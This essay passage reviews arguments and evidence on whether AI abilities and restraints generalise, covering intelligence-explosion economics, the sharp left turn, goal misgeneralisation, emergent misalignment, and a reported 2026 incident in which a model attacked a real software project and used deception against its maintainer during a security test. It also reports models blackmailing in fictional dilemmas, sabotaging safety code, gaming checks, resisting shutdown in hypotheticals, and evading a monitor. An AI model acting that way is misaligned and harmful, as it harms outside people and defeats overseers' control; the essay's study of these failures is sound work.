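These figures depend heavily on the tail of the distribution of idea values. A normal distribution has a thinner tail than an exponential one. A Pareto distribution, in which the share of ideas worth more than x is x^(−β), has a much heavier tail, so a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. The table shows how much the best idea improves when the number of ingredients doubles from 1,000 to 2,000.

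| Tail | Only pairs tested | Every subset tested |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6% | 42% |
| Exponential | 11% | 100% |
| Pareto, with β = 2 | 100% | A factor of about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |

Jones offers some evidence for a thin tail. With a heavy tail, each improvement tends to be large, so a constant number of valuable new ideas a year could sustain growth, whereas with a thin tail improvements are small and the economy needs more of them each year. The annual numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen substantially, as we would expect if the tail were thin. This evidence is indirect, because changes in patent law and in how universities reward publication also affect the counts. The counts also provide little evidence about rare ideas with unusual effects, such as a new way to train AI that makes every later search better.

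### AI as a search aid

Agrawal and colleagues model two ways AI could help researchers. It can give them access to more existing knowledge, as a search engine for scientific papers does. It can also predict which combinations will work, as the company Atomwise does for drug molecules.

In their model, a researcher can draw on only A^φ of the world's A ideas, where φ is between 0 and 1. If there are a million ideas, that is 1,000 of them when φ is 0.5 and about 32,000 when it is 0.75. In the long run, knowledge grows at the rate

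g = λn/(1 − φ)

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers and λ allows for duplicated work. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year and nobody duplicates anything (λ = 1), knowledge grows by 2% a year when φ is 0.5 and by 4% when it is 0.75.

Breadth could matter most here, because a language model has learned from nearly every field and its φ should therefore be much closer to 1 than any person's. If φ is exactly 1, the formula breaks down, and growth keeps speeding up as long as the number of researchers rises. However, the growth model assumes that anyone with access to two ideas can consider combining them. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students didn't think of using the fortress story, even though they had it in memory.

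The second kind of help affects how discoveries depend on the number of possible combinations, Z. Agrawal and colleagues make discoveries proportional to

(Z^s − 1)/s

where s measures how well the search copes with complexity. When s falls to zero, this becomes ln Z. Tiny differences in s have enormous effects. With 100 accessible ideas, the formula gives 69 units of discovery when s is 0 and 100 when it is 0.01. With 1,000 ideas, it gives 693 and 102,300.

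If s stays above zero by any fixed amount, growth eventually accelerates without limit. Agrawal and colleagues avoid this by assuming that s falls to zero, on the grounds that the growing number of combinations will overwhelm any search technology. They also find the assumption convenient, since the model would break down if growth were unlimited. So the model doesn't show that AI can't cause explosive growth. The assumption is reasonable for a system that has to check combinations one by one, but a system with good judgment can skip most of them. The assumption also concerns the very long run. AI could still speed up growth a great deal before there were too many combinations to search, and a temporary surge might be enough for the argument about catastrophic risk.

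### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In these models, discoveries never improve the intelligence that searches for the next ones. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than any person at designing machines could design a still better one, and that repeating this would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asks how large the returns would be from each round of improvement.

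Yudkowsky explains the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi's reactor ran at 1.0006. Because a small share of the neutrons came out late, its output doubled only every two minutes, which was slow enough to control. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could calculate all this beforehand, but Yudkowsky points out that nobody understands intelligence well enough to do the same for AI.

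He describes three possibilities. In the "fizzle", k is well below 1, because each further improvement takes exponentially more work. If improvement grows with the logarithm of work, as in the exponential-tail example, a million units of work produce ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 units of improvement, and adding those 13.8 units to the work changes the total improvement only in the fifth decimal place. In the "combustion", k is slightly above 1, as in the world economy, and AI gradually raises the growth rate. In the "explosion", k is far above 1, because an AI can quickly improve its own software or take over more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

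Yudkowsky supports the third possibility by pointing to human evolution, where later gains in ability did not take ten times as long as earlier ones. He adds that civilisation has compounded its discoveries without ever using them to enlarge or speed up the human brain. The history of language models gives some support to the first possibility. Training GPT-4 took roughly 100,000 to a million times as much effective computing power as training GPT-2, counting better methods as well as more chips. Progress continued because developers kept multiplying their inputs. This history doesn't show whether progress would continue if AI had to supply the improvements itself.

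Forethought, a research organisation, gives a simple test for this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). For software improvement to sustain itself, each doubling of research effort must at least double the performance of the software. Let r be the number of doublings in performance that come from one doubling of all the research done so far. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, each doubling of performance takes

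2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each further doubling takes | Time until performance is about 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 510 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 years |
| 1 | The same time | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 13% less time | 3 years |
| 2 | 29% less time | 20 months |

A modest error in r therefore changes the forecast from rapid progress to slow progress, or the reverse. According to Forethought, estimates from several kinds of software generally put r above 1, and the loop has a roughly even chance of accelerating. Progress would have to level off eventually, but there may be a lot of room for improvement first, because by one rough measure language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as people do.

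### A few insights or a great deal of content?

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued on a blog about whether a single project could get far ahead of everyone else in this way. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results secret, and comes out only when it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work.

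Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. The team was far ahead of others in using computers, a very powerful invention, but its tools didn't make it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones that build up across a large community of makers and users.

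Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a competitor can use its output in its further work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Engelbart's inventions helped his engineers but did not change their brains.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in the same way about what makes a mind capable. In the post "I Heart Cyc", Hanson sided with Douglas Lenat, whose Cyc project had people enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Lenat thought AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Yudkowsky expected more from better general methods of learning and reasoning. If ability comes mostly from knowledge, an AI has to acquire it field by field, and no single discovery will put one project far ahead. But a project that finds the last key insight might become capable in every field at once, if ability comes mostly from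 a few such insights.

Today's models partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson was right that AI would need a vast amount of content, since models learn from a large part of everything people have written, and developers still buy special training data for particular industries. He was also right that ideas spread between developers. Several companies now build models of similar ability, and OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis in the same month. But nobody had to enter the content by hand, because one general learning method can learn law, chemistry and poetry from plain text, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. The experiments that trained models in one field and tested them in others also found that general working methods transfer more easily than mastery of a subject.

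Neither result settles the argument about speed. Engelbart's tools couldn't do his job, so an AI system that could do the job of an AI researcher would be the first real test of Yudkowsky's reply.

### Why AI research matters most

Transfer into AI research matters more to the speed branch of the argument than transfer into any other single field, because a new training method might improve the next AI model, while a new theorem in geometry doesn't. This transfer may also be easier than most. AI research consists largely of programming, mathematics and computer experiments, and developers already train models heavily on the first two, so a model might need only near transfer to become good at it. That model could then help developers build training for biology or finance, and abilities would arrive quickly in those fields even if reasoning carried over poorly between them.

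Forethought argues that this would bring a sudden rise in total research effort. In March 2025 it estimated that the research effort available from AI was growing about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold and the computing power available for running models was growing 2.5-fold. Human research effort was growing by about 4% a year. If AI starts at 1% of human effort and can fully substitute for it, the total rises by 28% in the first year and grows nearly sixfold in the second. As with Bostrom's two-part system, people who watched only the total would see a jump, even though each part had grown steadily.

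From this, Forethought concludes that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. It calculates that this would take about a 600-fold increase in research effort over ten years, after accounting for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. In its conservative scenario, which assumes no self-sustaining software loop, effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

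The margin looks huge, but the calculation stretches past experience a long way. At 4% a year, research effort grows only about 50-fold in a century, so nobody has observed what a ten-million-fold increase does. If good ideas have an exponential tail and every test costs effort, the returns could be much lower. Someone who had tested a trillion (10¹²) combinations and then raised the total to 10¹⁹ would improve the best one by a factor of only

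ln 10¹⁹ ÷ ln 10¹² = 19/12 ≈ 1.6

The historical record doesn't rule out acceleration. Income per person has grown steadily for about a century, which suggests better returns, but the slowdown in US productivity growth suggests worse ones.

### Experiments and learning on the job

Thinking is also only part of research. If experiments take up 20% of a project's time and AI makes everything else 100 times faster, the whole project becomes

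1 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80/100) ≈ 4.8

times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would raise this only to 5. AI research has the same problem, since testing a new training method takes computing power and often days of waiting. Drug trials take years.

Forethought accepts this and assumes that a century of progress would require a further tenfold increase in effort. It expects AI researchers to choose experiments very carefully, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. If better planning halved the experiments needed in the example, the limit would rise from 5 to 10. Forethought also notes that AI researchers could be experts in many sciences at once and carry insights between them. Progress could average a century's worth even if particle physics and medicine stood still, as long as mathematics and computing moved fast enough.

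That last reply supports the argument about catastrophe less well. A century's progress in pure mathematics would give a system much less power than a decade's progress in robotics or weapons, so average progress across fields could rise quickly while laboratories and factories still limited progress in the dangerous ones.

Another limit is that people learn some skills only by doing the job. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, discussed this with Cotra in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025). He thinks AI will have to learn many tasks inside real organisations, where data comes in slowly and mistakes are expensive. A shopping agent that makes a mistake wastes its user's money, for example, while a research assistant that writes a bad report only wastes some time. He therefore expects AI to change the economy gradually, over decades.

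Ajeya Cotra, then a senior advisor at the funder Open Philanthropy, replied that transfer could remove this limit. She suggested that after ten million practice runs on video games, a system might need only 10,000 real examples to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. If a firm could supply 100 examples a day, the training would take 100 days instead of 274 years. She worries that AI companies will work mainly on speeding up their own research, put little effort into products, and then release a system that can learn almost any job from few examples, leaving people outside the companies with little warning.

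Narayanan agreed that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view. He would be most convinced if a model learned, almost entirely in a laboratory, a practical skill such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to a client. He was doubtful because models seemed to lack a basic sense of their situation. When he played rock-paper-scissors with new models and had them go first, he won every time, and one model said he must be good at reading robot minds. Cotra thought a few general abilities, especially noticing one's own errors and learning from few examples, might fix many such failures together.

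The published training experiments can't show how much transfer could occur, because they used small models and only a few fields. Cotra's proposal involves practice across as many domains as possible.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research have moved later, then earlier again. In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI codes autonomously by 2027. By January 2026 they had moved that milestone to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than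 stop using AI to write software.

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November 2026, made the largest change. All its authors now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down. That is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company.

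In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but says he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless progress slows. He thinks many forecasters were only catching up with what the companies had been reporting about their own pace. He also warns that small errors in estimating how fast progress is accelerating lead to large errors in the predicted dates. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano, whose 2018 essay is the best-known case for gradual progress, now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause.

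Many of these revisions followed a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In 2025, Narayanan told Cotra that his views would change substantially if evidence from inside the companies showed that they trusted AI with broad responsibilities, such as leading teams and moving large sums of money. Faster research at one company is a step towards that evidence, but it doesn't show that a model can learn what a client needs or how a factory runs without spending time there.

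## Do goals and restraints carry over as far as abilities do?

Developers can test a system's behaviour only in the situations they think of. If a system that was honest and obedient in those tests stays that way when it starts running laboratories or trading on markets, its wide abilities are mostly beneficial. The fourth step of the argument is that it won't stay that way, because goals and restraints carry over to new fields less readily than skills do. Some critics think restraint carries over more readily than skill. Experiments and several real incidents since 2025 have provided some evidence for each side.

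### Soares's sharp left turn

Nate Soares of MIRI set out the case in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in many video games and simulated worlds. The AI pursues whatever goals its operators describe in English. It lets certain characters remove it from a game, which stands in for letting people shut it down. It learns not to strip the landscape bare in Minecraft and to answer moral questions correctly, and the company decides that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes able to work in fields far outside its training. It still avoids fooling itself, as it learned to do, but it no longer accepts shutdown and starts to deceive people when that helps.

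Soares argues that very different tasks reward the same habits of thought, such as forming accurate beliefs and making plans that work. A simple logical structure underlies these habits, much as arithmetic underlies every problem about sharing apples. Training on almost anything therefore pushes a system towards the same way of thinking, which Soares compares to a well that things slide into. But this way of thinking is equally useful for any goal. He calls the goal a "free parameter" and sees no second well that pulls it towards what the developers wanted.

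Suppose that U(s) is how good a situation s is by the developers' standards, and V(s) how good it is by the standards the system has learned. At best, training ensures that

V(s) = U(s) for every situation s that came up in training

and leaves V open everywhere else. "Accept shutdown" and "accept shutdown when resisting would fail" lead to the same behaviour in every game where resistance is hopeless. Beliefs have this problem too, as Goodman's two hypotheses about emeralds show. The difference, which Yudkowsky stresses, is that a false belief eventually leads to a failed prediction, and the system can correct it. A system with the wrong goal gets no such surprise.

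Soares adds that better reasoning will itself wear restraints away. He argues that staying switched on helps with nearly any goal, so a system that reasons well will find reasons to resist shutdown. It will then drop a trained habit of accepting shutdown, as a person who learns arithmetic corrects a wrong sum. This last step assumes that the habit conflicts with something the system wants more. If the system wants people to be able to switch it off, clearer thinking should make it better at cooperating.

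Soares's main analogy is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but it produced people who ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They could not have reasoned about genetic fitness, since nobody had the concept. People now understand it and still don't pursue it. They invented condoms, and they would object if told to give up good food and calculate their fitness instead. Soares points out that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but hardly anyone is eager to replace their tastes with the pursuit of fitness.

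Other writers think humans did better than this by evolution's standard. Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* summarises replies by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who note that our species has not died out, that most people still want children, and that our descendants may settle other planets. Byrnes grants this but adds that birth rates in most countries are well below replacement and that nobody bids their life savings to be a sperm donor. The analogy has a larger weakness. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have made it their goal. A language model, however, is trained on a great deal of text about honesty and obedience before anyone begins to train it to be honest or obedient.

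Soares says in advance that good answers to moral questions would hardly change his mind, because he expects AI systems to get better at these as they get better at everything else. He admits that, as a result, people who doubt him now may go on doubting until it is too late. A technical understanding of how intelligence works might persuade him otherwise, and so might systems that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. A review of his essay, also titled *Sharp Left Turn*, emphasises that he is proposing a mechanism, not inferring one from abilities having spread further than alignment so far. Experiments on today's models can therefore test his premises but not the whole scenario.

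### Which claims the scenario needs

Victoria Krakovna and three colleagues, all then at DeepMind, separated the scenario into claims that could be true or false independently.

| Claim | Needed? | How it might come true |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities spread to many new domains | Yes | The system does much of its learning outside training, for example through notes it leaves itself |
| They spread to all these domains together | No | Skill in each domain depends on the same core of reasoning |
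| They spread suddenly | No | Many skills are waiting for one missing skill, such as understanding its own situation |
| Alignment methods that used to work stop working | Yes | The new system gets its abilities in a way the methods weren't designed for |
| People can't step in | Yes | They don't notice in time, or they notice but can't find a solution |

The two optional claims belong to the branch of the argument about speed, and without them the same danger remains but develops more slowly. One of the four later pointed out that a more general worry about AI assumes even less. It requires only that alignment methods fail in some important respect, such as detecting deception, and that people don't make up for the failure.

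### Judging is easier than doing

Beren Millidge (2024) argues the reverse of Soares's view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. He got the idea from a passing guess in a paper about training language models that a reward model, which scores answers, usually handles new cases better than the model that writes them. Millidge treats alignment as largely a matter of judging outcomes, and thinks judging is easier than acting.

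Some of his evidence comes from machines. A reward model is often just a small component added to a large language model, and it works well even though developers put little effort into it. Language models also judge ethical questions about as well as people do, because people love to discuss their values and the training text is full of those discussions. In mathematics, checking a proof generally takes much less work than finding one.

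He sees the same pattern in people. Young children know what they want long before they can get it, and far more adults can criticise a film than make one. He thinks people's troubles mostly come from not knowing what they want or being unable to bring it about, and seldom from mistaking a bad outcome for a good one. Caution is also easier to apply to values. A system that isn't sure whether an outcome would be good can assume it would be bad, but it has no equally safe assumption to make when it isn't sure how to build a bridge. Byrnes's example of judgement exceeding ability is that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but knows he is against it.

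Soares could accept nearly all of this. He expects an advanced AI to understand what people want but to want something else, just as people understand genetic fitness but want other things. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes the same point about neural networks. It argues that training favours simple solutions, which helps a model that acts smart in training to keep acting smart elsewhere, but gives less help to one that acts aligned. The main obstacle, on this view, isn't that the model misunderstands what its supervisors want. Millidge therefore needs a second premise, that a system's judgement will govern what it does. He says he doesn't fully understand how values get into the part of a system that acts from trained habit.

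He also accepts that a system may exploit a judge's mistakes if it searches for whatever the judge scores highest. Suppose the judge's score for a plan is the plan's true value plus an independent error, and each is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Out of 1,000 plans, the judge's favourite will score about 4.6 on average, and half of that is error. Out of a million plans, the favourite will score about 6.9, and half of that is still error. A longer search finds better plans here, but the judge also overrates them by more. If very large errors are more common than very valuable plans, a long search will mostly find plans that the judge has badly overrated.

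### How much a system learns without supervision

Byrnes tries to reconcile the two positions by asking how much an AI works out without anyone checking. While people follow each step, they can judge every new option, and Millidge's argument holds. An AI that keeps learning by itself will keep meeting situations nobody has judged. It gets endless feedback from the world on whether its plans work and its theories are true, but no comparable feedback on whether its plans are good.

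He illustrates this with a story instead of the usual comparison with evolution, which he thinks differs too much from how developers build AI. A demigod called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them a brain that learns, a dislike of pain, a taste for sweet food and a liking for new places. She tests them in Africa, where they behave as she hoped, and then leaves them alone until 2025. When she returns, she finds ice cream, people who explore imaginary landscapes from their sofas, and drugs that suppress the hunger she designed. All her drives still work, but people have invented thousands of options that she never considered when she chose those drives.

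Whether Ev should be pleased depends on exactly what she wanted, which she may never have decided. If doctors one day replace DNA with a sturdier molecule, her creations will have either carried out her plan or abandoned it, depending on what she meant by a goal whose possible meanings made no difference in prehistoric Africa. AI developers may also find that they never settled what they meant by an instruction, because they had not yet met the cases in which its meanings differ.

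Unlike Ev, developers can test thoroughly, look inside a model and try to give it the intended goal directly. Most importantly, they can stay and supervise the system while it runs, whereas Ev had to leave for 100,000 years. Byrnes thinks this supervision matters much more than tests before release, because no amount of watching people today would let him predict humanity's future.

He still leans towards pessimism. He thinks many optimists have in mind the way people use chatbots now, with a person supplying the judgement, and he expects this to end once AI can make open-ended progress by itself. An AI with a technical problem might apply all its inventiveness to the problem and none to rethinking its own motives, but he doesn't know how to guarantee that. There is also no precedent for a fixed goal surviving an unlimited series of new ideas. Developers could instead give AI human-like social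 feelings and accept whatever it comes to want, as parents do with their children, but he doesn't think current training produces such feelings by default.

His account suggests that restraint should hold up better when a model answers a question than when it works alone on a long task.

### Early experiments with games

The first clear laboratory cases date from 2022, and most involved systems much simpler than today's. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ignored it and ran to the far right, dodging monsters and jumping over pits as skilfully as before. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system's skills carry over to a new situation but the system uses them for a goal that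 merely coincided with the intended one in training.

Rohin Shah and colleagues found a similar case in Gopher, a DeepMind language model. They showed it examples of asking the user for two unknown values and then working out their sum. When every number in a sum was already given, Gopher still asked a question, such as what the value of 6 was.

These results match the pattern Soares describes, but they don't test his reason for it. The CoinRun agent did not reason about coins or survival. Its training had given it no occasion to learn the difference between two goals, and putting the coin somewhere else in a small share of the training levels made the problem much less common. Developers can train for a distinction once they think of it, so the remaining danger comes from distinctions they overlook.

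### Narrow training with wide effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, an effect they named emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with programs that have security holes and doesn't mention them. On eight questions about other subjects, chosen to bring out the effect, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions.

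In one control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a class on security. A model trained on these examples showed almost no misalignment. Both models had learned to write insecure code, so it was apparently the bad intent implied by the first set of examples that spread. In another experiment, the training examples were insecure only when a certain phrase was present. The resulting model gave misaligned answers only when the questions contained that phrase, so developers who didn't know it would have found nothing wrong.

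Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed later in 2025 that ordinary training can cause the effect too. Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks by passing the automatic checks without doing the work. It then misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the team asked it to help with safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. After standard safety training on conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Saying in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable worked better. The model cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by at least 75%.

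A model seems to have an internal representation of character traits that it applies in many situations. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, describes work that compares a model's activity on examples with and without a trait such as maliciousness. Researchers can use the difference to strengthen or weaken the trait. Qureshi also reports that unwanted traits can pass from one model to another through training data even after developers remove the visibly bad examples.

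*Selective Generalization* reports a consistent trade-off in which training that improves a model's abilities tends to harm its alignment. It also finds that mixing alignment data into the training is not enough to remove this trade-off.

Emergent misalignment doesn't clearly favour Soares or Millidge. It counts against the idea that a model's values are a collection of separate habits, because behaviour in unrelated fields changed together. That supports Millidge's view, since good training might spread in the same way. But 6,000 examples were enough to undo much of the character that OpenAI had given GPT-4o, so the spread of values is not in itself reassuring.

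### Teaching reasons

Jon Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic experimented on older Claude models to find training whose good effects carry over to new situations. Their main test put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could protect itself or reach its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmail. Anthropic reports that the most obvious remedy, training the model to behave well in very similar dilemmas, improved its score on the test but not its results on separate audits. Such training can do harm because it spoils the test as a way to detect misalignment while leaving most of the misalignment in place. OpenMind made this mistake in Soares's story.

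Other training carried over much better, although it looked nothing like the test. Training Claude on conversations in which it advised a person facing an ethical dilemma reduced its own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas to about zero. About 3 million tokens of this advice improved behaviour as much as 84 million tokens of examples resembling the test. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), together with stories about AIs that behave admirably, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) concludes that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both is best.

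This is the best experimental support for Millidge. A model that learned to judge other people's dilemmas acted better in its own, as he would expect if judgement governs conduct. What it learned from advice about everyday human problems carried over to a fairly different situation, a test of an AI agent under threat. But the test was fictional, and a rate of 19% would be alarming in a system with real power.

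OpenAI had less success with a related method. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an extra stage of training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI. The documents affected the model's behaviour in situations close to those they described, but the effect faded as the situations became less similar. On realistic tests of conversation and agentic work, it made little difference which kind of documents the model had been trained on. Since neither kind of training spread far, the result doesn't show that alignment is especially fragile. Training on documents may just be a weak way to change this particular model.

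Documents can also change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the rules they were supposed to follow, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given the same examples could end up with different values, depending on which rules their documents described. So Soares is right that examples only partly determine a system's goals. But the developers could fill in some of what was missing by explaining the rules, and evolution has no equivalent of this.

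Anthropic's first remedy improved results on the test but not on the audits, which supports Soares's premise that alignment can be shallow but doesn't show that alignment carries over less than ability does. Abilities often fail to carry over too. For example, training small models on mathematics left them no better at law. To compare the two, researchers would have to train one model on both skills and restraints in the same few fields, then measure how much of each carries over to increasingly different fields. They would also need a common scale, since there is no obvious way to say whether losing 20 points on a chemistry test is a bigger or smaller change than telling 20% more lies.

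### A model that called the attack harmful

The most detailed evidence from a leading model comes from an incident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately connected the test to the internet and switched off the usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried and failed to attack a real software project, and used deception to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had described its target as a simulated character.

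Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, asked whether this mistake caused the attack. When a long task outgrows the amount of text a model can handle at once, the model writes a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They tested nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16, and let the model continue 25 times at each level, with a simulator in place of the internet. They separately asked the model whether going ahead would be harmful.

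After about four clarifications stating facts that made the attack wrong, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was outside the rules and would harm a real person. But the clarifications did not change what it did, and it continued the attack in every run even when given all 16. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would do harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models, including Mythos 5. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from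 one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

Part of the gap resembles the one Gick and Holyoak found between noticing an analogy and applying it. The models could make the right moral judgement when asked, but often didn't raise the question themselves. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. Failing to raise the question can't be the whole explanation, though, because in the runs that included such reasoning, the model considered the harm at some point and attacked anyway.

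Mythos 5 also reasoned badly about whether its target was real. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file with instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep one. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial. It sometimes argued that a genuine exercise would never permit an attack on a stranger, so this stranger had to be part of the exercise. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such errors, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably to finish the task.

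These findings support Millidge's claim about judging, because the model recognised the harm in a situation its developers are unlikely to have trained it on. But they undermine the further premise he needs, that judgement will govern action. They also undermine his point about caution, because a system that treated doubtful outcomes as bad would have stopped as soon as it suspected that the maintainer might be real.

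Soares did better, having warned that good answers to moral questions are weak evidence of what a system will do. But in his story, the AI's training against fooling itself carries over without trouble, whereas in Mythos 5 the reasoning itself became distorted. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had rewarded whatever conclusions let the model complete its tasks. In most security exercises the targets really are simulated, so the model would seldom have been penalized for believing they were. If the researchers are right, whether a system thinks accurately depends on how people train it, and developers have to work for accurate thinking as they do for good goals.

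This also wasn't a sharp left turn, in which a model's abilities carry over to a new domain but its restraints don't. Developers train models to break into computers, and the exercise called for that skill, so the restraint failed in a familiar domain, during a long task without supervision. That fits Byrnes's account better than Soares's, although Mythos 5 had not been learning for itself over months or years, which is what worries Byrnes most.

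### Whether newer models behave better

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security exercises to find out whether the incident was a fluke, and ran eight models several times on each. The table shows how often each model reached the last stage of an attack on somebody outside the exercise, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning for stopping earlier.

| Model | Reached the last stage | Main reason for stopping |
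|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's perfect score looks less impressive given its reasons, because a more able model with the same attitude might have gone ahead. Models did go ahead more often as ability increased, from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Soares would predict a rise, and the removal of practical obstacles is enough to explain much of it.

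The results for Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 suggest the opposite. These recent, capable models hardly ever attacked and usually said that attacking would be wrong. If training produced this restraint, that would be good evidence that developers can extend restraint along with ability. But these models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of its runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from recognising the test. The possibility that models behave better because they recognise a test is the one behind Bostrom's treacherous turn and Hinton's Volkswagen effect.

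GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite difficulty. In 89% of its runs, it correctly said that its results were fabricated, so it might have behaved better with real people at stake. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. A model's belief that nothing is real is also a poor excuse if it can form that belief during real work. In 0.76% of its internal use of models for such work, OpenAI has found signs that the model suspected it was in a simulation.

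Serious cases seem to be rare so far. In September 2026, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million test transcripts that showed signs of internet access. Claude found four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as severe. In those four, models had reached real systems while believing they were in a closed simulation. But Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's automatic monitor would probably have missed one of them, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A model that wrongly convinces itself that breaking a rule is justified may also convince its overseers, without intending to deceive them.

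## Would keeping AI systems narrow lower the risk?

Developers can't yet rely on a model's restraints to hold in every domain where it is capable, so some researchers propose limiting those domains. Narrow systems are easier to predict. A top chess program makes moves that no person could foresee, but it only plays chess. Governments could restrict general systems by law, or developers could build many specialized systems instead of one general system. Developers could also build a general model but leave dangerous subjects out of its training.

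### Restricting a combination of properties

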